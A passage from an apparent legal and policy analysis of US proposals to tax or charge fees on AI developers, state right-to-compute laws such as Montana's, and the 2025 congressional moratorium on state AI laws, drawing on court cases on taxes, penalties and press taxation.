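Representative Greg Casar's bill taxes use more directly. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the lowest rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* post, Casar said that he used two measures, AI revenue and tokens, to stop companies from "gaming the system" by redefining a token. The token measure uses fair market value, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. At the lowest rates, a developer with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe $300 million on that revenue. The token measure would increase its tax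 only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave many of them away.

Casar aims to support workers, and the money would pay for a federal agency that funds jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) also argues that the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax advantages of automation. The tax is therefore also meant to deter companies from replacing workers, whether or not the model that replaces them is powerful. This is clearest for open-weight models, because a company that runs one would owe the tax only if it used the model to cut workforce costs.

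Economists disagree about whether to tax AI. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, expect an AI-specific tax to slow adoption without raising enough to ease the country's debt, and would rather reform taxes on capital. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood accept token taxes on final consumers in Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, but would exempt business purchases so that the tax doesn't discourage companies from using AI in production. Casar responds that profits may have nothing to do with AI, while a tax on AI use raises more money as machines replace more workers. A tax on training would face the same objection about production, and developers could also avoid it by training abroad unless the government taxed domestic sales of the finished model.

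### A tax that brings votes

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate) is the only bill in the table that uses a compute threshold. It applies to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from four kinds of AI business: developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations; AI data centres; computing infrastructure; and advanced robotics. A company can therefore be liable without making a model. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) names Tesla, Nvidia and Dell among the companies the bill would cover.

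The amount owed doesn't rise with compute, but it jumps far more sharply than in the invented example. A company worth $4 billion with AI receipts of $199 million would owe nothing. If it took in another $2 million, it would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half the company, which would cost existing owners about $2 billion. The Treasury would also adjust the compute threshold each year to account for more efficient training. If developers could train an equally good model with half the operations, the threshold would presumably fall to 5 × 10^24.

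The bill's stated purpose is to spread wealth, but the shares also carry votes. A seven-member federal commission would use those votes to promote several goals, including public safety. Its representatives on a company's board could pursue those goals even against the company's financial interests. With half of the votes, the commission could block decisions that need a majority, and its directors could press a developer to hold back a dangerous model. The legal scholars behind the idea want this influence, and in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* they describe a public that owns part of the largest AI companies and has a say inside them. The bill could therefore restrict capability through ownership, whatever its effect on the cost of training.

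One way to tell whether a tax or fee is meant to raise money or to restrict models is to ask whether its sponsor would be satisfied if every developer paid in full and trained the same models as before. Casar and Salinas would be, because they would have the money they wanted, but a legislator who wanted to keep dangerous models off the market would not.

### Fees that pay for oversight

New York's fee has a narrower purpose than any of these taxes. Under the RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, the state's financial regulator charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act, so the total depends on what the office that runs the register spends.

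The act doesn't specify what each developer's share is proportional to. If the office cost $12 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would owe $2 million. If shares were proportional to revenue, a developer with 60% of the group's revenue would owe $7.2 million. Neither amount would change a large developer's plans. The greater risk is that the act's ban on operating unregistered also covers a large developer that has filed but not paid, so a developer that disputes its bill may have to pay it before contesting it.

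Developers' main protection is that fees may cover only administrative costs, but this limit is weak if the office grows. The 2025 House moratorium on state AI laws would have set a similar limit, allowing only reasonable, cost-based fees. The EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms pay for their own supervision, also caps each platform's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income. In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this.

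### When a tax becomes a penalty

Congress has broad power to tax, but a payment that punishes unlawful conduct isn't a tax. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax of 10% of annual net profit on companies that employed children below set ages. Congress had passed the tax to get around a recent ruling by the Court that it could not ban goods made with child labour. A company owed the full 10% whether it employed one child for a day or 500 for a year. It owed nothing if it had made an honest mistake about a child's age, as is usual for an offence. Labour inspectors could also enter its factories.

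Fifteen years later, in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), the Court unanimously upheld a $200 annual tax on firearms dealers. Sonzinsky, a dealer, argued that Congress's true purpose was to suppress the trade. The Court answered that every tax discourages something, that this one raised some revenue, and that judges should not look for hidden motives behind a law that works as a tax.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned the payment that most Americans owed under the 2010 health care law if they had no insurance. Congress had called it a "penalty", but the Court voted five to four to uphold it as a tax. For most people it cost far less than insurance, and it applied whether or not they knew they were breaking a rule. The tax authority collected it without criminal punishment, and people who paid it instead of buying insurance had obeyed the law.

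The first invented design would probably pass this test. It rises with the amount of training, doesn't depend on the developer's intent, and leaves the training lawful. The second is closer to *Bailey*, because a single operation over the threshold costs $100 million. But the developer still pays in proportion to its computing, and raising some revenue might be enough to pass. A rate of $1 billion per 10^24 FLOP would be harder to defend as a tax. For Sanders's bill, a court would also have to decide whether taking half of a company's shares is a tax or a seizure of property that requires compensation.

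These tests matter much less to Congress than they did in 1922, because courts now read its power over interstate commerce broadly enough to support most direct rules on AI. They matter more when a protective statute forbids a government to "regulate" AI without mentioning taxes. *NFIB* suggests how a court might read such a statute. The Court held that the same payment was a tax under the Constitution but not under the Anti-Injunction Act, which bars most lawsuits to stop a federal tax before anyone has paid it. For that act, the Court relied on the label Congress had chosen. A state might then escape a ban on "regulation" by calling its charge a tax, unless the statute directed courts to look at what the charge does.

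A tax would also be slower to challenge than an order. Taxpayers normally have to pay a federal tax and then sue for a refund. Federal law also keeps most lawsuits against state taxes out of federal court if the state's own courts offer an adequate remedy. A small developer might not be able to come up with $200 million while it waited for a court to rule.

### Taxes that single out the press

A genuine tax can still violate the First Amendment if it singles out speakers. In *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Louisiana's 2% tax on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to 13 newspapers, 12 of which had opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. The Court found that the tax was a device to limit the circulation of information.

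In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 14 of 388 newspapers paid the tax in 1974, and one publisher paid about two thirds of the total. The Court held that a special tax on the press, aimed in practice at a few large papers, gave the state too much power over them. The publisher had no evidence of a hostile motive, and the Court didn't require any. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), Arkansas taxed general magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports ones. The tax depended on content because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it was taxable.

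A compute tax resembles Minnesota's in that it taxes an input to production, has a large exemption and falls on a handful of payers. The comparison holds only if training or running a model counts as speech. The state could also cite *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), in which the Court let Arkansas tax cable television while exempting newspapers, because the tax applied to about 100 cable systems and didn't depend on what they showed. A tax on five or six AI companies would be closer to Minnesota's, and one with a discount for models that gave "balanced" political answers would depend on content, as the tax in *Arkansas Writers' Project* did.

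### What remained when the firearms tax fell to zero

The dealers' tax in *Sonzinsky* came from the National Firearms Act of 1934, which also charged $200 each time someone made or transferred a machine gun, a silencer, or a short-barrelled rifle or shotgun. In 1934 that was about the price of a new submachine gun, so the tax was nearly prohibitive for many buyers. Congress never raised it, and inflation made it a modest surcharge. Owners also had to register the weapons. A buyer today must send fingerprints and a photograph to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and wait for its approval.

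In July 2025 Congress cut the $200 tax to zero, effective January 2026, for everything the act covers except machine guns and destructive devices such as grenades. Republican senators had wanted to remove silencers and short-barrelled guns from the act through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that ending the registration didn't qualify, so they removed only the tax. ATF reportedly received about 150,000 electronic applications on 1 January, compared with about 2,500 on a normal day. Many buyers had postponed purchases to save $200, so the first-day figure overstates how many people the tax had permanently deterred.

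Gun owners and advocacy groups sued in Texas and Missouri, arguing that courts upheld the registration requirement as a way to collect a tax, so Congress can't apply it to weapons it no longer taxes. The government replies that makers and dealers still pay annual taxes under the act, and that Congress could require registration anyway under its power over interstate commerce.

A compute tax would probably need a register of training runs, which could outlast the tax in the same way. If the law also required approval before each run, as the firearms act does before each transfer, developers would still need permission after the tax rate had fallen to zero. A Senate majority too small to overcome a filibuster against a cap on AI models might still pass a tax on them through reconciliation, though the President could veto it. Reconciliation rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget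 is merely incidental, so a tax high enough to stop all large runs might not qualify, because it would raise no revenue.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act's comparison test

Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. It forbids state and local governments to tax internet access or to impose "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if, for example, the state doesn't charge it at the same rate on similar goods, services or information bought by other means. Courts therefore have to find an offline counterpart and compare how the two are taxed.

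Two Illinois cases depended on whether the court considered an online business similar to an offline one that was treated better. In 2013 the state's highest court struck down a law that made retailers collect tax if they advertised through commission-based links on Illinois websites, because retailers with similar arrangements in print or broadcasting had no such duty. In 2019 an appeals court upheld Chicago's 9% tax on streaming services. The challengers pointed out that the city taxed jukeboxes and some live performances more lightly, but the court didn't consider those similar to streaming.

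A chatbot subscription fits the act's definition of electronic commerce, which includes selling services or information over the internet. It is less clear which offline service the subscription should be compared with. If a state taxed AI tutoring but not human tutors, a developer could claim discrimination, and the state would answer that software and a teacher provide different services. A tax on training is harder to challenge under the act, because a developer training a model on its own machines isn't yet selling anything over the internet. If the developer rents the machines through a cloud company, the act may cover the rental, and a state that taxed it more heavily than a lease of physical servers would risk violating the act.

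The act also defines a tax as a charge meant to raise government revenue, and excludes a fee for a specific privilege, service or benefit. New York could argue that its assessment only recovers the cost of oversight and so isn't a tax. The act binds only states and local governments, so it would not stop Casar's bill or Sanders's.

A model state law, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, would avoid the search for an offline counterpart. According to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025), the Alliance wrote the text and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mainly conservative state legislators and businesses, adopted it in July 2025. The act compares AI services with other software, which is much easier than comparing them with a human tutor. It also prohibits any tax "levied specifically on the computing power" used to develop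 or operate AI, a ban that requires no comparison. Both of the invented designs would violate that ban.

A state could try to avoid the model law's ban on discriminatory taxes by taxing every computation above 10^26 operations, whatever its purpose, knowing that hardly anyone except AI developers runs one that large. A developer would reply that such a tax singles out AI in practice, and the model law doesn't specify whether a court should look at the wording of a tax or at who pays it. The law also doesn't mention regulatory fees. Its findings express only the "sense" of the state that cities and counties should not enact discriminatory taxes, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban binds them. The ban would not bind a later legislature, which could repeal the law in the same bill that created the tax.

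## State right-to-compute laws and what they cover

ALEC's tax proposal would block one kind of indirect restriction, but ALEC also promotes a much broader model law, the Right to Compute Act, which would require states and cities to justify almost any restriction on computing. Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted such a law. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in January 2025 and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). ALEC adopted its own version four months later.

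### What Montana's act covers

Under Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), "government actions" that restrict people's freedom to own computational resources privately or use them for "lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard is close to strict scrutiny.

The Montana Legislature's *2-10-203. Definitions, MCA* (2025) defines a government action as a "law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit, or administrative practice". A state or local body must have "enacted" it, and it must restrict the "common or intended use" of computing resources by their owner or the owner's "invitees". In property law, an invitee is someone the owner has invited onto the premises. A developer that rents servers could argue that it is the cloud company's invitee, but a court might decide that a paying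 customer is not one.

Under the act, computational resources include any tool or system, digital or analogue, that helps to process, store or send information, such as chips, data centres, software and trained models. The act protects owning and using these resources, but doesn't mention developing, releasing or selling them. Training a model uses computers, so the act covers it. If a rule only stopped a developer from selling access to its model, the developer might have to argue that the rule restricted its customers' use.

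The phrase "lawful purposes" could weaken the act. If a city banned models above a certain size, it could argue that running one was no longer lawful, so the act didn't protect it. A developer would answer that the phrase refers to what the computing is for, such as designing a drug, not the computing itself. The developer's reading is more convincing, because under the city's reading every ban would be exempt from the act.

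The act's central sentence describes restrictions on computing, then adds another phrase that could narrow the act considerably, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This phrase may be the legislature's view of all such restrictions, or it may be a condition for the act to apply. If it is a condition, a challenger would first have to prove that a restriction infringed constitutional rights, and the act would add little to the constitution. The act's findings support the first reading because they apply the strict test to "any restrictions". The word "citizens'" also leaves room to argue that the act doesn't protect companies.

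A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
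- preventing or ending common-law nuisances, such as excessive noise, from data centres

The list is not exhaustive, so the state could also cite the need to prevent a cyberattack or the spread of a biological weapon. It would still have to show that its particular restriction was necessary.

As introduced by Zolnikov, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required the compelling interest to be one "in public health or safety". The enacted text omits that limit, so Montana may be able to rely on other aims, such as protecting privacy, if they are important enough. Some commentary still quotes the old wording as the law, including a March 2026 article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute, and the Mountain States Policy Center's *Montana sets the pace with the Right to Compute Act*.

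The Mackinac Center also reports that legislators removed a requirement to build a shutdown mechanism. The first draft required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to switch the AI off and return to human control within a reasonable time. Under the enacted text, the operator only has to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must take account of a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. A plan the operator prepared under federal rules is enough.

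Even this lighter duty has large gaps. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act doesn't define. It excludes systems that answer questions or generate content in natural language if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content. A power company that relied on a general-purpose chatbot to help run its network might therefore not have to write a policy. When a policy is required, the act sets no deadline for writing it and doesn't require the operator to follow it.

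### The four routes under Montana's act

Suppose a Montana official made the call described earlier, complaining about a model and mentioning the cloud company's state contract. The developer would argue that such pressure is an "administrative practice", and that legislators listed practices as well as laws in order to cover informal acts. The state would answer that nobody "enacted" a phone call, that one call isn't a practice, and that the cloud company, not the state, closed the account. The state would probably win unless the developer found several such calls or a written instruction to make them. The act doesn't mention requests, threats or pressure through a third party.

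The act fits a purchasing condition better, because the definition includes both "condition" and "policy". If Montana refused to hire contractors that used a certain model anywhere in their business, a contractor could argue that the state was restricting how it used its own computers. The state would reply that the contractor could decline the work, and that choosing a supplier restricts nobody. The contractor's argument would be good if the term governed its work for private clients, but weak if the term covered only state work. The act doesn't mention contracts, so a court would have to decide whether to distinguish buying from regulating, as courts do in preemption cases. The model's developer would have a weaker case than the contractor, because it would lose only sales, which the act doesn't mention either.

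A registration duty that works as a licence is the easiest of the four to challenge, since the definition includes permits and tests. If a state agency barred developers from running a large model until it accepted their filings, the state would have to meet the strict test. A filing that takes effect on receipt is harder to challenge. The act has no provision on whether a reporting duty counts as a restriction. A developer could argue that a ban on operating without filing still restricts its use of computers until it files. The state would answer that a short form restricts nothing, and that the same act requires infrastructure operators to write a policy. The state would have the better case if the only penalty for not filing were a fine.

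The state would defend a capability-keyed tax by pointing to another change in the text, the removal of "fee" from the first draft's list of government actions. It would argue that legislators chose to leave charges out, and that a developer that pays the tax can compute as much as it likes. A challenger would answer that a "law" or "ordinance", both still on the list, imposes the tax, and that a charge nobody can afford restricts use as much as a ban does. Legislators may have removed "fee" only so that cities wouldn't have to defend every small administrative charge under strict scrutiny. A modest tax would almost certainly survive. A court could uphold or strike down a prohibitive one, because the act has no rule for deciding when a charge becomes a restriction.

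### Governments the act cannot bind

In practice the act mainly limits agencies, counties and cities. It hardly limits the legislature, which would normally be the body to create a statewide tax or register. The definition covers any "law", but the act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal it or write an exception into a new tax law. The act's findings trace the right to the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution, which do bind the legislature, but the courts decide what those clauses protect and may disagree with the findings.

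The act cannot limit federal agencies, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court held that a state could not tax a bank that Congress had chartered. Montana's legislators also defined a government entity as a state or local body and added that nothing in the act should be read to preempt federal laws. A Montana company therefore could not have used the act against the Pentagon's order to contractors or the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5.

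Montana's act doesn't bind other states either. A large developer based in Montana would still have to register in New York before operating a frontier model there. Since most frontier developers are based in California, the act offers them little protection for now, except at any data centres they use in Montana.

### The first lawsuit under the act

The first reported lawsuit under the act concerns land use. Cub Cloud AI, a company with 18 employees, runs an 850-square-foot data centre in an industrial part of Missoula and wants to add a building. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *A new fight begins over data centers in Montana* (2026), the company sued the city in autumn 2026, weeks after the council changed its zoning rules for data centres. Cub Cloud says the new ordinance makes expansion impossible and that a larger site would cause no noise, smells or other nuisance. The city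 attorney, Ryan Sudbury, replies that the act does not give data-centre companies the right to locate wherever they want. As of late November, no ruling had been reported in this or any other case under the act.

An ordinance is a government action, so the case may depend on what "restrict" means. The city can argue that it regulates land and that the company may compute elsewhere. But Flathead Beacon's *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reports that city staff said in July that Missoula's new zoning code allowed data centres only in heavy industrial areas, of which the city had none. If that is still true, the company can reply that "elsewhere" means outside the city. If a court agreed, it would be treating a land-use rule as a restriction on computing because of its effect. That reasoning would also help someone challenging a purchasing condition or a tax.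 A court could still uphold the ordinance as a way to prevent nuisances, but the city would have to explain why a noise limit wouldn't be enough for such a small site.

The act has already influenced local officials without a court ruling. In July, Missoula County, which makes its own rules for land outside the city, adopted a moratorium on data centres for up to a year. The county's lawyers now think the act "likely makes an outright local ban untenable", according to Kidston's *Missoula County accepts report in pursuit of data center regulations*. The county may extend the moratorium while it writes permanent rules covering issues such as noise, water use and backup power. A residents' group that drafted more than 70 pages of its own rules called the act its main obstacle, according to KPAX's *Missoula community members craft proposed data center zoning regulations*. The group argues that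 its draft is narrowly tailored because it regulates buildings and their documented effects on neighbours.

Montana has used simpler wording for cryptocurrency miners, whose computers earn digital money by processing transactions. The Montana Legislature's *76-2-1003. Right to mine digital assets, MCA* (2025) bars cities and counties from keeping these businesses out of industrial zones or imposing requirements on them that they don't impose on data centres. A judge can apply that rule by reading a zoning map and comparing two sets of requirements. Cub Cloud would have a much easier case if the rule also covered data centres.

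### The model act and the bills in other states

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's central sentence and its definition of government actions, which omits "fee". It leaves out Montana's duty on critical infrastructure but still lists such a duty among the compelling interests. ALEC featured the model act in a March 2026 policy guide and warned there that broad licensing schemes could keep new companies out of the market, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

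| Text | Official acts covered | What it protects | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, SB 212 | Laws, policies, conditions, tests, permits and practices that state or local bodies enact | Owning and using computing resources | In force since April 2025 |
| ALEC's model act | Same as Montana | Same as Montana | A model for legislators |
| New Hampshire, HB 1124 | Any restriction by a state or local body | Owning and using, plus property, expression and privacy rights in those resources | Senate sent it for study in May 2026 |
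| Ohio, HB 392 | Laws, rules, permit requirements and administrative practices of agencies and local governments | Use, development, deployment and possession | Out of committee, no House vote |
| South Carolina, H. 4657 | Same as Montana | Same as Montana | No progress beyond its first committee |

The New Hampshire bill is broader than Montana's act because of a small change in wording. Its central sentence, reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), begins "No government entity shall restrict". The bill defines "government action" much as Montana's act does but doesn't use the term in that sentence. A developer could therefore challenge an official's telephone call without showing that anyone had enacted it, but would still have to prove that the official, not the cloud company, had restricted its computing.

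The New Hampshire House passed the right-to-compute bill by voice vote in March 2026, but in May the Senate referred it for further study (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026). On the same day, the House voted 304–11 to set aside a separate bill that would have stopped towns from making special rules for data centres (Rains, *House sets ‘by right’ data center zoning bill aside in decisive vote*, 2026). Representative Keith Ammon, the main sponsor of the right-to-compute bill, had co-written the data centre provision and moved to set it aside.

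New Hampshire legislators had also considered CACR 6, a constitutional amendment to protect individuals' right to use "computation resources" from infringement. It would have bound the legislature itself, but the word "individuals" might have excluded companies. A House committee opposed it 17 to 0, and the House rejected it in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *New Hampshire House Bill* (2025).

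Ohio's bill protects more activities than Montana's act, since it mentions developing and deploying computing resources, but it covers fewer official acts. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* expressly leaves the legislature free to pass any law. It also omits the words "policy" and "condition", so a contractor would have to argue that a purchasing term was an "administrative practice".

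A House committee amended the Ohio bill and approved it by nine votes to four in June 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Journal, Wednesday, June 10, 2026* (2026) records several changes. One lets agencies decide how their own employees use AI. Another replaced "preventing and remediating" nuisances from data centres with "remediating" alone, so a city might have to wait for a nuisance to occur before acting, whereas Montana's act allows prevention. The full House has not voted, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year.

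South Carolina's bill follows Montana's act closely. The House sent it to the Labor, Commerce and Industry committee in January 2026, and it had gone no further by June, according to LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026). The regular session had ended by then.

None of these texts has a clause on indirect restriction, although some supporters expected Montana's act to prevent it. The Mountain States Policy Center wrote that the act would protect activities such as cryptocurrency mining from rules that targeted them under the "mask" of environmental or zoning concerns. The act has no test for identifying such pretexts, so a court would have to rely on the general word "restrict".

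*The Right to Compute Act*, an undated model law with no named author, does address indirect restriction. It bars local governments from imposing "discriminatory" utility rates or regulations on computing devices. Rates are discriminatory if they differ substantially from those for similar uses nearby after allowing for the cost of service, so Oklahoma's rule that large electricity customers must pay their full costs would probably be allowed. The clause doesn't mention purchasing conditions or informal coercion. Another provision forbids any law that limits a person's computing power, with no exception for a compelling interest. It would therefore prohibit even a narrow restriction on a model that had helped someone make a weapon.

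### Whom the right protects

Supporters of these laws want to require the government to justify a restriction before it takes effect. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology, makes this case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He objects to rules based on how much computing power someone uses, such as Executive Order 14110, because they apply before anyone has done harm. He argues that states should "punish harmful conduct, not generalized capability", and that laws on fraud and harassment already cover much of that conduct.

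In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault say it would be an infringement if, for example, a family needed special approval to run a powerful AI system at home, or a start-up could not release software until it cleared a vague licensing process. They accept that California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 covered only the largest developers, but argue that it would have made lower thresholds easier to introduce later.

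Critics answer that these laws mainly protect large companies that own a lot of computing power. Many governments are restricting data centres, but hardly any are trying to restrict home computers. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports the critics' warning that the laws could make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. The Frontier Institute, a Montana group that worked for the act and backs the Missoula lawsuit, has promoted the act as a way to attract investment in AI and data centres.

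Supporters can point to Cub Cloud, a small company, but its case also shows that a small owner may need outside help to use the act. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group, represents the company and hopes to set a precedent for other states. A ruling for Cub Cloud would also help the owner of a data centre a thousand times larger, although the larger site would probably make more noise and use more power, giving the city better reasons to restrict it. The strict test therefore does not protect every owner equally, but a large company can better afford to find out in court how far the test protects it.

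Critics also object that the test could block rules meant to prevent a disaster. Barkley replies that the government can still regulate whenever it has a compelling interest, and that Montana's act lists several. That answers the claim that the act forbids safety rules, but not the concern about how much evidence a state needs before it can act. Suppose specialists think there is a one-in-ten chance that a new type of model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A state that must prove a restriction "demonstrably necessary" may have to wait until someone shows that the model can do this, and by then people may already have downloaded it. If the state could act on the specialists' estimate instead, there would be a nine-in-ten chance that it was restricting a model that could not have given such help.

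Which mistake is worse depends on the harm. Barkley's approach works well for fraud, because courts can punish it afterwards and victims can recover some of their losses, but less well for a virus that nobody can take back once it spreads. A state could reduce the conflict by requiring models to be tested for that one danger before release and restricting only those that fail. Such a rule would be far easier to defend under Montana's act than a cap on every large model, but a court would still have to accept a prediction as proof that the test was necessary.

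## Federal bills to block state AI laws

A right-to-compute act limits only the state that passes it, but Congress could limit every state at once. Some members have tried to do so since 2025, so far without success. Their bills describe the laws they would block in quite different words, and each would leave states different ways to restrict AI indirectly.

### The House moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Section 43201(c) would have barred states, cities and counties from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into" interstate commerce (reproduced in Transparency Coalition, *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025).

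The three verbs clearly covered a cap on model size or a permit that an official could refuse, but it was less clear whether they covered taxes and state purchases. The words "otherwise regulating" suggest that limiting and restricting are forms of regulation, so a state could have argued that it was only raising money or choosing a supplier, not regulating. It might also have argued that the ban did not cover a cap on training because a model still in training had not yet entered commerce.

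The section then listed laws that states could still enforce. A law had to meet three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning, procurement and reporting so that people could adopt AI more easily.
- It could not impose a design, performance, data-handling, documentation, liability, tax, fee or other requirement on AI, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same manner on other systems with comparable functions.
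- Any fee or bond had to be reasonable and cost-based, and had to treat AI like comparable systems.

The second condition covered several of the indirect routes, because it listed documentation requirements (such as safety filings), performance requirements (such as limits on test scores) and taxes (such as those based on a model's capabilities). But the list was part of an exception, so it determined only which laws lost the exception. A state could have argued that its tax didn't "regulate" AI and so didn't need the exception. A developer could have replied that the main rule must cover such taxes, and this would have been the better argument, because Congress would otherwise have had no reason to deny them the exception.

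The equal-treatment test would have worked well against a tax on training runs above 10^26 operations, since ordinary software isn't taxed this way. It would have done little against a tax on the electricity used by all large data centres, because that tax doesn't apply specifically to AI systems. New York's charge for running its frontier-model office would have broken the limit on fees even though it covers only the office's costs, because only AI developers pay it and the limit required comparable systems to be treated alike.

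The House joined the three conditions with "and", which probably made the exception narrower than it intended. A general consumer fraud law and an ordinary sales tax on software both treat AI like other software, but neither has the main purpose of helping AI, so both fail the first condition. To defend these laws, a state would have had to show that they did not regulate AI at all. It might well have succeeded, but then the equal-treatment condition would have had almost no use. Changing "and" to "or" would have caused a worse problem, because a ban on large models charges no fee and would have qualified under the third condition alone. The House needed to exempt laws that help AI and, separately, laws that treat it the same as other software.

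States could also have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state that wanted to ban large models could therefore have done so directly, by making it a misdemeanour to release one.

The moratorium covered state purchasing only in part. A statute governing which AI systems agencies buy is a law, and the reference to procurement in the first condition suggests that the drafters expected the ban to reach such statutes. An agency that declined to renew a contract would not have been enforcing a law, and the market participant exception might have protected it anyway. The ban also did not cover informal coercion, because an official who phones a cloud company isn't enforcing a law or regulation.

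### Objections to the moratorium

Senator Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, objected that the ban would reach well beyond laws on AI development. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) listed privacy laws in 17 states that let consumers opt out of automated profiling, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities. Under the ban, states could still have prosecuted people who spread fake sexual images, but victims could have lost the right to sue.

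The definitions support much of this criticism. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from data analytics or statistical modelling that produced a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. That would cover a landlord's software for ranking tenants, even if nobody considered it AI.

Cantwell also warned that states would lose control over their own use of AI. Maryland, for example, bars its agencies from buying AI systems that lack adequate guardrails. A state that could not enforce such a rule would have been less free than a private company to choose its software. Her memo applied the ban to purchasing "policies" as well as laws, but the moratorium's text mentioned only laws and regulations. In June 2025, 260 Republican state legislators, 259 Democrats and one independent signed a letter opposing the moratorium.

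The Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority defended the moratorium in an unsigned summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*. It argues that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country, and that states should adopt "tech-neutral" policies instead of a patchwork of conflicting laws. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about consumer protection if general laws survive, but the House text left it unclear whether they would. The summary does not discuss taxes on AI or answer the warning about states' own rules for buying it. Its only explanation about purchasing is that states accepting the federal money would have to use federally negotiated contracts or equally cost-efficient ones. Its main reply to critics was that states could avoid the moratorium by declining federal money, which was true only of the Senate's version.

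### The Senate's broadband condition

Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium in June 2025 as a condition on federal money, partly to satisfy the rules on budget reconciliation. The bill provided $500 million for AI infrastructure through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. A state that took the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI restrictions for ten years.

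The committee said that the condition applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take part of the $500 million. Critics feared that it would also put the older broadband money at risk, because the bill placed the condition inside the existing programme. After $25 million was set aside for negotiating bulk contracts, the new money averaged about $8.5 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the programme, compared with about $758 million from the original fund. Few states would have given up an AI law they valued for $8.5 million, but nearly all would have hesitated to keep one if it meant losing the larger sum.

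The Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to its grants within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5% of certain highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money if the state refused to expand the programme. That money made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. A condition on the $500 million would have been well within those limits, but a new condition on money already promised for rural broadband would have been easier to challenge.

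At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt general laws, such as those on child safety, that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Courts would have had to consider a general law's effect, but the wording did not define how much burden was too much. Blackburn soon withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Cruz also voted to remove it, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed the idea.

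### The executive order of December 2025

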